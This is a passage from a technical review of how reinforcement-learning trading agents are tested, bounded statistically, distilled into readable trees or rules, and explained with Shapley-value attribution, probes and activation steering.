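The volume cap can fail when high volume does not mean that many people want to trade. On May 6, 2010, a fund used an algorithm to sell a large number of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 index. The algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume, regardless of price or time. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, waiting buy orders had already shrunk from $6 billion that morning to about $2.65 billion. The regulators warned that high volume is not a reliable sign of liquidity. If traders pass the same contracts back and forth, volume rises, and an algorithm tied to volume sells faster even when few lasting buyers remain. A 10% cap would have offered little protection because the algorithm's 9% target was already below it.

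An agent that never trades satisfies all five properties, so they need a sixth requirement, that the agent buy all 1,000 shares by the deadline. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* similarly points out that a policy with a better average cost may be unacceptable if it occasionally fails to complete an order meant to reduce risk. But a completion requirement can conflict with the volume cap. If 400 shares remain in the last minute and only about 1,000 shares trade each minute, the cap allows the agent to buy roughly 100. People have to decide in advance whether the agent should break the cap or miss the deadline.

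### Tests, statistical bounds and proofs

A test checks one run of the policy. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a test case as a starting state plus a key that fixes every random draw in the simulator, so developers can replay a failure exactly. Running the policy produces a trajectory, and a function returns 0 if the trajectory passes and 1 if it fails. For the volume cap, the function would return 1 if the agent exceeded 10% in any minute.

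Many clean runs can support a statistical bound. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this approximation to surgeons who have seen no complications in more than 30 patients. For the buying agent, 3,000 clean runs give an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher, 3,000 clean runs would occur less than 5% of the time. A broker handling 2,000 such orders a day could still average two failures a day. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean runs.

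The bound applies only to the distribution the runs came from. If the simulator produces a spread above ten ticks in one run out of 1,000, about three of the 3,000 runs would include a wide spread. Three runs without a failure are too few for the 3/*n* approximation, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 63% for the failure rate in wide-spread markets. The overall figure of 0.1% is correct for the simulator's usual mix of markets, but it offers almost no reassurance about a day when the spread stays wide.

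The runs must also be independent. Three thousand orders replayed from one trading day share the same news and many of the same traders, so they contain much less information than 3,000 separate markets. If developers repair the policy after a failure, they need fresh runs, because the repair may fit only the cases they have already seen. The behaviour of a strategic trader who adapts to the agent does not follow a fixed distribution.

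A proof about a set of states covers all of them, however rarely they occur. For the spread rule, a verifier could consider every quantity from 1 to 1,000, every remaining time from 30 seconds to ten minutes, every spread from 11 to 100 ticks and every possible imbalance. If it proved that the policy never sends a market order in this set, the result would hold at a spread of 60 ticks even if the simulator had never generated one. It would also hold whether the wide spread came from a new regime, the agent's own purchases or another trader's deliberate action.

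Proving the volume cap also requires a model of the market, so the proof holds only for markets that fit the model. Marzari and colleagues add that over long horizons, worst-case methods tend either to miss rare failures or to greatly exaggerate them. Developers may therefore be able to prove the spread rule for every state in a large set, but have only a statistical bound for the volume cap.

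## Policies written as short rules or trees

People can check properties like the spread rule more easily when they can read the policy. Developers can build an agent from readable parts, or train a neural network and then fit a simple model, called a surrogate policy, to imitate it. A surrogate is a reliable guide to the original only in states where the two agree, so it matters which states developers use to compare them.

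### Agents built to be readable

J.P. Morgan's 2018 order-placement engine was an early attempt to make a learned agent easier to understand. Bacoyannis and colleagues arranged its policies in a hierarchy, with upper levels that make decisions less often than lower ones. If such an agent had an hour to buy 1,000 shares, an upper policy might decide every few minutes how many to buy next and how patiently, while a lower policy chose prices every second. Each lower policy has its own short-term reward and time horizon, and developers can use rules from trading experience to build the upper level.

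Dividing the agent into an upper and a lower policy narrows the search for an explanation. If the agent sends an expensive market order, a developer can check whether the upper policy called for fast trading or the lower policy badly carried out a plan to trade slowly. But each policy can still be a neural network, so the developer may learn which one caused the order but not why.

Vyetrenko and Xu (2019), in *Risk-Sensitive Compact Decision Trees for Autonomous Execution*, made the whole policy readable by writing it as a decision tree. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as "is the spread above three ticks?", and each path through them ends at a leaf that names an action. Their agent traded a liquid futures contract and had only two actions, placing each child order passively as a limit order or aggressively as a market order.

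The agent's state consisted of the quantity left and a few market variables, which Vyetrenko and Xu selected from a larger set by statistical regression. They divided each variable into bins. In their example, four variables have two, two, three and four bins, which gives 48 states. With two actions per state, the agent has to learn 96 values, few enough to store in a table.

Ordinary Q-learning fills such a table by trial and error. After each step it compares the current estimate with what happened:

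*d* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

Here *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. A positive *d* means that the result was better than expected. Vyetrenko and Xu used a risk-sensitive version, which transforms *d* before it updates the table:

*U*(*d*) = (1 − β)*d* if *d* > 0, and (1 + β)*d* if *d* ≤ 0

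*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α*U*(*d*)

The learning rate α sets the size of each correction. When β is 0, good and bad surprises count equally. As β rises towards 1, good surprises count for less and bad ones for more.

Suppose the agent has one order left to place. A limit order gains one tick half the time and loses one tick half the time, while a market order always costs 0.4 ticks. When β is 0, the agent values the limit order at 0 and prefers it. When β is 0.5, the limit order's value settles at −0.5, because a good result is then a surprise of +1.5, which counts as +0.75, and a bad result is a surprise of −0.5, which counts as −0.75, so the two cancel. The market order is still worth −0.4, so the agent now prefers it.

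The experiments showed the same shift. With β at 0 the agent placed only passive orders, and with β at 1 it placed only aggressive ones. Raising β lowered both the average result and its variance, so the trader could choose β according to how much risk they would accept. A standard algorithm then converted the finished table into a tree.

In simulation, the tree agent's execution cost was 32% lower than that of an existing non-learning strategy, but the standard deviation of the cost was 27% higher. The agent used passive orders, which the simulator assumed had no market impact, so its simulated cost may have been too low.

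A reader can also see what such a tree does in some unseen states, because its outermost bins have no outer limit. If the bin for the widest spreads covers everything above three ticks, the tree treats a spread of 15 ticks the same as a spread of four. However, the tree does not show how much training data supports each leaf unless the developers print the number of samples beside it.

### Fitting a tree to a finished policy

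Many developers would rather keep the neural network's performance and explain the network afterwards. The obvious way is to record the states it visits and the actions it takes, then fit a tree to these pairs, a method called behavioural cloning. The tree's mistakes can lead it to states missing from the record, as can happen with bots that imitate recorded trades.

VIPER, the method that Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) introduced in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, deals with this by collecting data from the tree's own mistakes:

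1. Run the original policy, record its states and actions, and fit a first tree.
2. Run the tree and record the states it reaches.
3. Query the original for the action it would take in each of those states.
4. Add these examples to the data, fit a new tree, and repeat. At the end, keep the best tree.

VIPER also gives more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly. It draws each training example with a probability proportional to

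*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where the values are those of the original policy and the minimum is over all actions. Suppose the original chooses an order worth −0.2 ticks. If the worst alternative is worth −0.6, the weight is 0.4. If the worst alternative is worth −0.21, the weight is only 0.01, so VIPER draws the first state 40 times as often as the second.

Bastani and colleagues give a mathematical example in which a policy that almost always agrees with the best one earns far less than a policy that rarely does. The best policy walks left along a corridor and turns off at one particular point to collect a reward. In a 300-step version of the task, a policy that always walks left disagrees with the best policy only once, at the turn, and earns 0. A policy that always walks right disagrees with it almost everywhere, but reaches a different reward that is nearly as large and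 earns more than 299 out of a possible 300.

The trees that VIPER produced matched the original networks in three simple tasks and came close in a harder one:

| Task | Score of original network | Score of tree | Nodes in tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole (balancing a pole) | 200 | 200 | 3 |
| Simplified Pong | 250 | 250 | 31 |
| Atari Pong | 21 | 21 | 769 |
| Half-cheetah (simulated running) | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

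Without the weights, the tree needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly, and even the 769 it needed with them are a lot to read. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a computer can always list the rules that led a VIPER tree to an action, but people cannot work through a deep tree themselves.

Developers can prune a large tree, though they risk losing the rules for rare conditions. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) removed the branches that their policies used least. Because some seldom-used branches turned out to be crucial, they reran the policy after each cut and rejected the cut if the reward fell too far. In a spacecraft-landing task, a tree with 32 leaves kept 78% of the original network's average reward, compared with 90% for the full tree of 1,024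 leaves.

This safeguard protects a rare branch only if the test runs reach it. Suppose a trading tree has a branch for spreads above ten ticks, and no test run has a spread that wide. Cutting the branch makes the tree easier to read and doesn't change the measured reward, but the tree no longer has a rule for wide spreads.

### A trading policy reduced to one comparison

VIPER needs a market or simulator in which the tree can trade, and it has to query the original policy repeatedly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) presents EXPLAIN, which needs only a fixed record of the original policy's trajectories, with the policy's action probabilities and an estimated value for every action in each state. Its surrogate is a softmax regression, which scores each action by a weighted sum of the inputs and converts the scores into probabilities. A reader can see from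 the weights which inputs matter.

Dispoto and colleagues start from a mathematical lower bound on how much worse the surrogate can perform than the original. The bound has one term for the advantage of the surrogate's actions and another for the distance between the two policies. They simplify the distance term and train the surrogate, π_θ, to make the following quantity as large as possible:

E[*A*_E(*s*, *a*)] − η Σ_s Σ_a (π_θ(*a*|*s*) − π_E(*a*|*s*))²

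The original policy is π_E, and *A*_E is the advantage of an action under that policy. The first term averages over states the original visited and the actions the surrogate would choose there, and it penalizes departures from the original that lower expected return. The second term penalizes every departure, whatever its effect on return, and η sets the weight of this term.

The first term matters because a simple surrogate cannot copy every decision. For example, it might have to choose the wrong order either in 99 quiet states, costing 0.02 ticks each, or in one state just before a large price move, costing 5 ticks. Plain imitation would accept the single mistake, while the advantage term favours the 99 small ones, which cost only 1.98 ticks in total.

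The trading experiment used data from a limit order book. At each step the agent could hold one unit long, hold one unit short or stay out of the market. Its inputs included the time, prices and volumes. The original policy used a separate boosted-tree model for each action, and each model added up the predictions of many small decision trees. Most inputs had high importance scores by the usual measures for such models, so the scores did little to explain what the agent was doing.

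The quantities waiting at the best bid and the best ask dominated the surrogate, with weights close in size but opposite in sign. Dispoto and colleagues read the policy as a single rule: go long if the bid size exceeds the ask size, and go short if it is smaller. This is the sign of the queue imbalance, which Gould and Bonart had found to predict the next price move. The surrogate was profitable, and Dispoto and colleagues judged that it performed satisfactorily compared with the original.

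The rule made its profit in a setting without transaction costs, where the reward was the position multiplied by the next price change. In a real market, an agent following this rule with market orders would pay the spread each time the longer queue changed sides. It would often do better to stay out, but the rule doesn't include that option. The experiment therefore shows that EXPLAIN can find a simple pattern in a complicated policy, but not that the pattern would make money in a real market.

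Dispoto and colleagues tested only linear surrogates, so their results do not show how well the method would explain a more complicated policy. Suppose that when the bid queue is longer than the ask queue, an agent buys if the spread is narrow but sells if it is wide. A weighted sum of the spread and the two queue sizes cannot represent this reversal. The surrogate would have to leave out part of the policy, and its weights would not reveal the omission.

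Weighting by value can also make a surrogate less reliable for finding forbidden orders. If an order breaks a rule but doesn't reduce the agent's reward, its advantage may be close to zero, and VIPER may seldom draw the states where the original sends that order. EXPLAIN's second term penalizes a mismatch there, but no more than a harmless mismatch of the same size. A surrogate can therefore reproduce the original's profit while misrepresenting the orders that a regulator would ask about.

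### High fidelity in the wrong states

Fidelity is the share of states in which the surrogate π̂ chooses the same action as the original π. For a set *S* of states, it is

*F* = (number of states in *S* where π̂(*s*) = π(*s*)) / (number of states in *S*)

In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) measured it for surrogates fitted on the states that the original policy visits. They ran each trained policy for 1,000 episodes and labelled every state with the policy's action. They then fitted a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to the full record. ReShap also calculates Shapley values, which score each input's contribution to a decision, but does not use them to choose the training states. The test domains, none of which involved trading, were the Atari games MsPacman and RoadRunner and the spacecraft task LunarLander, with the pole-balancing task CartPole as a baseline.

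Fidelity was a poor guide to performance. For one LunarLander policy, the tree agreed with the original in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%, but the tree earned 45.6% of the original's reward and the logistic regression earned 198.4%. Two of the Atari policies always took the same action, so any surrogate could match them by repeating it. If a trading agent waits in 99% of the states it visits, a surrogate that always waits has 99% fidelity but explains none of the agent's trades.

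The Atari trees also show that a short tree can be hard to understand. Their inputs were 16 numbers that a neural network had extracted from the screen, so a typical node tested whether feature 13 was at most 0.81. A trading surrogate built on learned summaries of the order book would have the same problem.

For unseen markets, the main difficulty is that visited states are mostly ordinary ones. Suppose a trading agent visits 10,000 states, and only 20 of them have wide spreads. If the surrogate is right in all the others and wrong in all 20, its fidelity is

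0.998 × 100% + 0.002 × 0% = 99.8%

More data from the same market would not change this figure, because wide spreads would still make up about 0.2% of the states. Anyone who trusted the surrogate would be wrong about what the agent would do whenever the spread widened.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, found a milder version of this problem. He fitted simple surrogates to a neural network around 50 chosen inputs and measured the squared difference between the surrogates' predicted probabilities and the network's. The difference averaged 0.054 over the whole neighbourhood of each input, but 0.109 very close to the input, where the surrogate was meant to explain the network. The overall score weights each region by its number of samples, so a surrogate can be badly wrong in a small region with little effect on the score.

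Developers should therefore report fidelity separately for wide spreads, thin queues and other conditions that matter. They should also report the number of states in each group, because estimates from small groups are uncertain. Even if the surrogate had matched the original in all 20 wide-spread states, the 95% upper bound on its disagreement rate there would be 14%, assuming the states were independent.

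### When a close copy fails with the original

A surrogate can also copy the original policy accurately in new market conditions and still lose money, because the original loses money there. Zernikov (2026) studied such a case in *What Does Deep Hedging Actually Learn?* His agents hedged call options on the S&P 500, which gain value when the index rises. Each agent sold the index short to offset falls in the option's price and adjusted the amount daily. The agents usually sold less than the hedge ratio, which is the amount per option given by the standard Black-Scholes formula.

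For each test year from 2015 to 2023, Zernikov trained an agent on earlier data and then searched for a short formula that reproduced its hedge ratios. The 2017 formula takes the Black-Scholes ratio, adds *m* − 1.045, and keeps the result between 0 and 1. Here *m* is the index's forward price divided by the call option's strike price. If *m* is 1 and Black-Scholes gives a ratio of 0.50, the formula gives 0.455.

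The formulas make it easy to see that the agents are betting on a usual pattern in which expected volatility rises when the index falls. This rise supports the option's price, so a smaller hedge is enough. But the index fell by 19.9% in 2022, and on days when it fell, rising volatility offset only 7.9% of the option's loss from the fall. Both the agent and its formula earned less reward than Black-Scholes that year. In 2023, the results of both varied more than those of Black-Scholes.

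On average over the nine years, the formulas' hedge ratios had a correlation of 0.995 with the agents' ratios, and the formulas earned more reward. In 2022, the formula earned significantly less than the agent, even though the correlation was 0.999 and the average error was the smallest of any year. Small differences in the hedge ratio can be expensive, depending on which days they occur. Zernikov set transaction costs to zero, so the results do not show how the formulas would compare with the agents after costs.

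*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a related result for neural networks that predict numbers. Some surrogates imitated a network closely but predicted the real data worse than simple linear models trained directly on that data. Close imitation therefore doesn't guarantee that a surrogate keeps the predictive accuracy that made the network useful.

### Comparing the policies in states nobody has visited

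Developers do not have to wait for rare states to occur. Without simulating a market, they can make up, for example, 10,000 states with wide spreads, query the original policy in each one and add the answers to the surrogate's training data. Zernikov queried his agents both in familiar states and in some outside their usual paths. *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026) used only random inputs. It queried the policies of 243 simulated creatures on 1,024 inputs each, then fitted simple rules to half of the answers and tested them on the other half.

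Random inputs suit an order book less well, because many would describe impossible books, with negative queues or a bid above the ask. When Burger generated new census records by adding random noise to real ones, about 73% broke a physical constraint, such as the rule that a capital gain cannot be negative. Keeping the correlations between the variables did not help. A small tree fitted to random order books would use some of its few branches on states that can never occur.

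*Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a stricter approach, in which the surrogate must match the original throughout a plausible region, not just at sampled points. If both are decision trees, a computer can check this efficiently by comparing their leaves. Developers would still have to decide which region is plausible, and they could not simply base it on past data.

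Even a surrogate that matches the original agent perfectly may reproduce an arbitrary trading order in a state absent from the original's training. Developers still benefit from seeing that order before the agent sends it. But the original's action values are also untested in such states, so VIPER and EXPLAIN may give the wrong states the most weight.

### Trading with the simple policy itself

The other option is to discard the original policy and trade with the simple one, as Vyetrenko and Xu's tree did in simulation. Fidelity to the original then no longer matters, because the policy people read is the one that sends the orders.

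The simplified Pong tree had a perfect average score over 50 games, but a formal check found that the paddle could swing back and forth and miss the ball when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The original network did not fail in this case, although Bastani and colleagues could not rule out other failures, so the tree would have been misleading as an explanation of the network. When the tree itself was the player, they could easily repair it by adding one question at the top that led to a safer action in the dangerous region. A second check proved that the repaired tree never lost.

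A simple policy may perform worse, and how much worse depends on the task. Even with up to 1,024 leaves, Ringer and Tokic's tree for the half-cheetah scored 5,023 points, while the original network scored 8,898. In one version of LunarLander, their tree scored 233 and the network scored 149. In trading, Hudson River Trading would have made less profit if it had replaced its learned policies with its easily read rule.

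Developers still have to test a readable policy in new markets, since a rule can be clear and work badly. But they can find and change the policy's behaviour directly. If a tree sends market orders at every spread above three ticks, they can add a check at the top that blocks those orders above ten ticks unless time is short, and confirm the change by reading a single branch.

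## Measuring which inputs drive the orders, and looking inside the network

Developers who keep a complicated policy can still ask how much each input contributed to a particular order. Suppose an execution agent sends a market order to sell with probability 0.9, up from its usual 0.2, when it has little time left and the queues point to a falling price. Feature attribution divides the 0.7 difference among the inputs.

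### Dividing the credit

The best-known way to divide credit is the Shapley value, which Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a joint result among the players of a game. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) illustrates it with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has two. Any two parties together can pass a vote, but none can alone, so each gets a third of the credit, including the party with two seats.

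For a policy, the players are the inputs. Let *F* be the set of all *n* inputs, and let *v*(*C*) be the average probability of the order when only the inputs in the set *C* are available. The Shapley value of input *i* is

φ_i = Σ_{*C* ⊆ *F*∖{*i*}} [|*C*|! (*n* − |*C*| − 1)! / *n*!] · [*v*(*C* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*C*)]

The last bracket is the change in probability when input *i* becomes available. The weights make φ_i the average of this change over every order in which the inputs could become available. For the selling agent, the values might be:

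| Available inputs | Probability of a market order |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.2 |
| Time left only | 0.5 |
| Queue imbalance only | 0.3 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Time left adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes second, so its score is 0.45. Queue imbalance adds 0.1 or 0.4, so its score is 0.25. The two scores add up to the total effect, 0.7. Shapley values are the only scores that always do this, are equal for inputs with identical effects, are zero for an input that never makes a difference, and can be summed across models when the models themselves are added together. However, they do not show that the two inputs' combined effect (0.7) is much larger than the sum of their separate effects (0.3 + 0.1).

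Beechey and colleagues also warn that researchers have to specify what a score explains. An input can influence the agent's action, the reward the agent then earns, or the agent's estimate of that reward. An input that strongly influences an order may make the result worse.

SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations) estimates Shapley values for a model's output. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) makes many small changes to one input state, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them. This simple model is in effect a surrogate policy for states close to the original. Saulières notes that researchers first built both tools for classifiers. To apply them to a trading policy, developers treat the probability of one action, or the weight of one asset, as the output and repeat the calculation for each action or asset.

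### What replaces a missing input

A network needs a value for every input, so making an input "unavailable" means replacing its value with another. The choice of replacement can change the explanation.

Suppose an agent has seen only two order books, equally often. In the first, the bid is 100, the ask is 101, and the agent sends a market order with probability 0.2. In the second, the bid is 102, the ask is 103, and the probability is 0.6. To explain the 0.6, a developer keeps the bid at 102 and replaces the ask. Conditional replacement uses only asks that occurred with a bid of 102, so the ask stays at 103. Marginal replacement draws from all recorded asks, so half the time it uses 101 and creates a book with the bid above the ask.

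The table shows marginal scores for three policies. The policies behave identically in both recorded books and in a book with a bid of 100 and an ask of 103, where each has a probability of 0.2. They differ only in the impossible book.

| Probability in the impossible book | Score of the bid | Score of the ask |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| 0.0 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

A developer could therefore reach three different conclusions about policies that always trade identically. Someone could also exploit this. According to *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022), Slack and colleagues manipulated a model's explanations by changing its output only on inputs unlike the real data.

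Conditional replacement avoids the impossible book, but it gives the bid and the ask 0.10 each for all three policies. If the first policy in the table reads only the bid, marginal replacement is right to give the ask a score of zero, while conditional replacement wrongly gives it half the credit because the two prices always moved together.

A third method draws each missing input separately, which breaks even more of the relationships between the inputs. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated this version the clearest. An explanation of an order that analysts find clear may therefore be calculated largely from order books that no exchange could display.

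Conditional replacement is also hard to calculate. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) points out that when there are many inputs, we cannot read directly from the data how the missing ones are distributed given the others. This is harder still in a new market, because if the agent has never met a spread of 15 ticks, there are no records with that spread from which to draw the queues. Marginal replacement would still produce a score, but it would do so by combining the 15-tick spread with queues from days when the spread was narrow.

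### Scores for larger policies

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires a value for every subset of the inputs. An order book summary with 40 numbers has 2^40 subsets, or about 1.1 trillion. Beechey and Şimşek avoid this calculation by training two additional networks in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The first learns to predict the policy's action probabilities when some inputs are hidden. Many states look the same once those inputs are hidden, so it learns the average of the probabilities across those states, which is the *v*(*C*) in the formula. The second learns to produce the Shapley values for any state in one step.

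The method was tested on versions of the code-breaking game Mastermind. In a version with eight inputs and 53 states, the exact values could be calculated, and the method's mean squared error against them fell below 0.01. In the largest version, with 36 inputs and at least 280 billion states, training took about as many updates as in versions with far fewer states. Exact values were not available for that version, so the result shows that training converged but doesn't establish that the explanations were right.

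The method's guarantee covers only states that the policy visits. In an unseen state, the explaining network and the policy both extrapolate, and their errors may be unrelated. Beechey and Şimşek also found that explanations can go out of date. When they trained the explaining network alongside an agent, with only one or two updates per agent update, the network's error rose sharply as the agent improved. Ten or more updates kept the error fairly low. A broker that retrains its agent would therefore have to update the explaining network as well.

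### Attribution in three trading studies

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2023), in *Domain-adapted Learning and Interpretability*, used SHAP on agents that traded UK natural gas futures as part of research for the energy company Shell. The agents chose each day whether to buy, sell or hold. The most important input in both 2014 and 2020 was the daily change in the closing price. Of the other four inputs in the top five in 2014, three mattered less in 2020 and one dropped out of the top 20. Wang and colleagues conclude that developers need to retrain such agents regularly.

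The agents were retrained every year, so the shift does not show how one policy responds to a new market. The 2020 scores may differ because the market had changed, the policy had changed, or both. Chance also plays a part, since agents with the same set-up but different starting weights ended up holding different positions. Those positions suggested that some agents followed trends while others bet on reversals.

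A separate experiment tested a group of inputs more directly by training agents with and without data on gas demand, production, imports and storage. The average Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its variability, was 0.94 with these data and 0.96 without them, and its standard deviation rose from 0.24 to 0.41. This comparison shows whether the data helped, which a SHAP score for the agent's actions cannot do.

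de la Rica Escudero, Garrido-Merchán and Coronado-Vaca (2024), in *Explainable Post hoc Portfolio Management Financial Policy*, combined SHAP, LIME and a general measure of feature importance. Their agent divided money between cash and the shares of Apple, Visa, Alibaba, Adobe and Sony. It trained on data from 2015 to 2017, traded from 2017 to 2018, and observed each share's opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. Apple's closing price was the most important of the 20 inputs.

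They also imagine an investor who sees from a positive score that Alibaba's opening price raised the agent's allocation to Apple. The investor remembers that good news about Alibaba lifted technology shares in general, and concludes that the agent understands how markets are connected. But the agent received no news, and nobody changed Alibaba's price to test whether it affected the allocation. If the score had been negative, the investor could have said that good news about Alibaba drew money away from Apple.

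Raj (2025), in *Adaptive and Regime-Aware RL for Portfolio Optimization*, goes further and treats an explanation that makes economic sense as support for the policy. The agent observed asset returns and the estimated probabilities of hidden market regimes. Raj reports that SHAP identified the Treasury-bill spread (a gap between interest rates) and recent volatility as the main drivers of the agent's allocations, and concludes that its decisions were shaped by meaningful economic patterns rather than spurious correlations. The paper gives no SHAP scores. Its definition of the agent's state also doesn't include the spread or volatility as separate inputs, although similar measures helped to train the model that estimated the regimes.

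Even if the attribution is right, it is weak evidence that the agent would behave well in a new regime. A high score for volatility shows that volatility affected the allocation, but not that the agent changed the allocation by the right amount or would do so at a level of volatility it had never seen. In Raj's held-out test, the PPO agent earned a higher return relative to risk than an equally weighted portfolio, but its largest fall from a peak was 72.58%, compared with 28.91% for the equal weights. Responding to volatility evidently did not prevent a very large loss. Zernikov's hedging agents also relied on a sensible economic pattern and did worse than a standard formula when that pattern weakened in 2022.

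Economic intuition is more useful for finding faults in an agent than for confirming that it works. If an execution agent's orders depend heavily on the number of the trading day, for example, developers have good reason to suspect that it has memorised its training data. A sensible-looking list of inputs is much weaker evidence of a sound policy, because the policy can use the right inputs in the wrong way.

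### Testing the story behind a score

Researchers who study video-game agents often don't run experiments to test the explanations they draw from saliency maps, which are heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, found 46 claims that relied on such maps. Forty of them proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

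Atrey and colleagues then tested three explanations by changing the games. In Breakout, where players bounce a ball against a wall of bricks, a popular explanation was that the agent had learned to aim through a gap in the wall. The map did highlight the gap, but when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the highlighting did not reliably move with the gap.

In Amidar, a maze game, the maps highlighted the displayed score, as if the agent used it to find its way. Atrey and colleagues froze the score, reset it, made it count down or replaced it with random numbers. The agent did worse in every case, by different amounts, yet the maps stayed much the same even when its behaviour was quite different. Enemies close to the player had looked more prominent on the maps than distant ones, but the third test found that they were not.

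Atrey and colleagues recommend using the maps to suggest hypotheses, and stating each hypothesis so that an experiment could prove it wrong. For a trading agent, one hypothesis might be that queue imbalance has a high score because the agent has learned that a long sell queue precedes a price fall, so it sells faster. Developers could lengthen the sell queue in a simulator, keep the rest of the book consistent, and check whether the agent sells faster. They would have to repeat the test at wide spreads before relying on the explanation there. Scores alone may not suggest a clear hypothesis. For example, most inputs scored highly for the trading policy that Dispoto and colleagues later reduced to a single rule.

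### Reading and changing the network's activations

Attribution relates a policy's inputs to its outputs. Other methods examine the activations, the numbers that a network calculates in between. A probe is a simple model trained to predict a quantity, such as recent volatility, from these numbers. If it predicts volatility well on new data, the activations contain information about volatility. The network may not use that information, though, so researchers also use steering, which means changing the activations and checking whether the output changes as expected.

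In *Understanding the Inner Workings of a State-Space Foundation Model*, Mohl, Bismuth and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to a model of the order book. Their network was trained to predict the next message sent to an exchange, such as a new order or a cancellation. Models of this kind can also generate order flow for simulated markets. The network used Mamba-3, a design that keeps a fixed-size memory and updates it as each piece of a message arrives. It was trained on messages for eight large U.S. stocks from 2022 to 2025 and did not receive the order book itself as input. The main tests used 2,014 windows of 500 messages each for Google's shares in January 2026.

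One of the quantities they looked for was order-flow imbalance, which measures net buying pressure over a period. While the best prices stay the same, it equals the growth of the bid queue minus the growth of the ask queue. If the bid queue grows from 3 lots to 5 and the ask queue grows from 2 to 3, the order-flow imbalance is 2 − 1 = 1. Moret and Lillo's first market maker had problems because it observed the queues but not this kind of flow.

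The table shows how much of the variation in each quantity a probe explained. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The second column comes from a network with the same architecture but random weights, and the third from the best prediction based on snapshots of the order book.

| Quantity | Trained network | Random network | Order-book snapshots |
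|---|---|---|---|
| Order-flow imbalance | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Traded volume | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Volatility | 0.51 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Quantity waiting in the book | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.64 |

The random network serves as a control because a large memory can retain traces of recent messages without any learning. It scored only 0.01, so the trained network's ability to track order flow came from training. The trained network learned less about the quantity waiting in the book, probably because 500 messages affect only part of the book.

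To steer the network, Mohl and colleagues took the average memory *m*_high for the third of windows with the most buying pressure and the average *m*_low for the third with the least. They then changed the current memory *h* to

*h*′ = *h* + α(*m*_high − *m*_low)

As α increased across the range found in real windows, the predicted probability that the next message would be a buy rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Pushes of the same size along thirty directions built from shuffled labels had no comparable effect. The network therefore uses what it has learned about order flow, at least to predict the next message.

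The effects were less consistent when the network generated 50 messages and a simulated exchange processed them. Steering towards high volume raised the median volume from 25 shares to 187. Steering towards selling produced more selling but no clear fall in price, and steering towards volatility did not make prices more volatile. Steering's effect on one prediction may therefore be a poor guide to its effect on a whole trajectory.

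The probes also missed the conditions that matter most for stress tests. For Meta and Microsoft, the probe explained almost none of the variation in order-flow imbalance. The results across the eight training stocks are consistent with the probe explaining about 80% of ordinary variation and very little of the rare, extreme bursts. The probe still ranked the windows by buying pressure fairly well, including for two stocks absent from training. A developer using such a probe as an alarm might therefore learn that selling was heavy, but not that it was ten times heavier than usual.

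### A market regime that the researchers had supplied

Probes can also find information that researchers accidentally put into the network. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mamba's Selective Gate in Financial Markets*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied a network that predicted five-day stock returns, using daily data from 2004 to 2025 on 50 large U.S. companies, along with economic indicators. The "gate" in the title controls how much each new observation changes the network's memory.

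Roy and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the trading network's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. In an earlier version of the study, these features identified rising, falling and sideways markets with a perfect F1 score of 1.00. (F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of actual cases found.) But the market labels came partly from variables that the trading network also received as inputs, and the researchers had trained that network to predict the labels as a side task.

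They then removed three overlapping inputs and the side task, and limited each date's sample to companies that belonged in it at the time. They also tested a second set of labels that did not depend on the inputs.

| What the classifier used | F1, original labels | F1, independent labels |
|---|---|---|
| Features of the trained network | 0.398 | 0.343 |
| Features of an untrained network | 0.364 | 0.314 |
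| The raw inputs | 0.435 | 0.341 |
| Random guessing | 0.077 | 0.315 |

The trained network was now hardly better than the untrained one, and on the independent labels every method was close to chance. With only the overlapping inputs or only the side task, F1 stayed at about 0.40 or below, so the perfect score required both. The gate's average value also differed by only about 1% between falling and rising markets.

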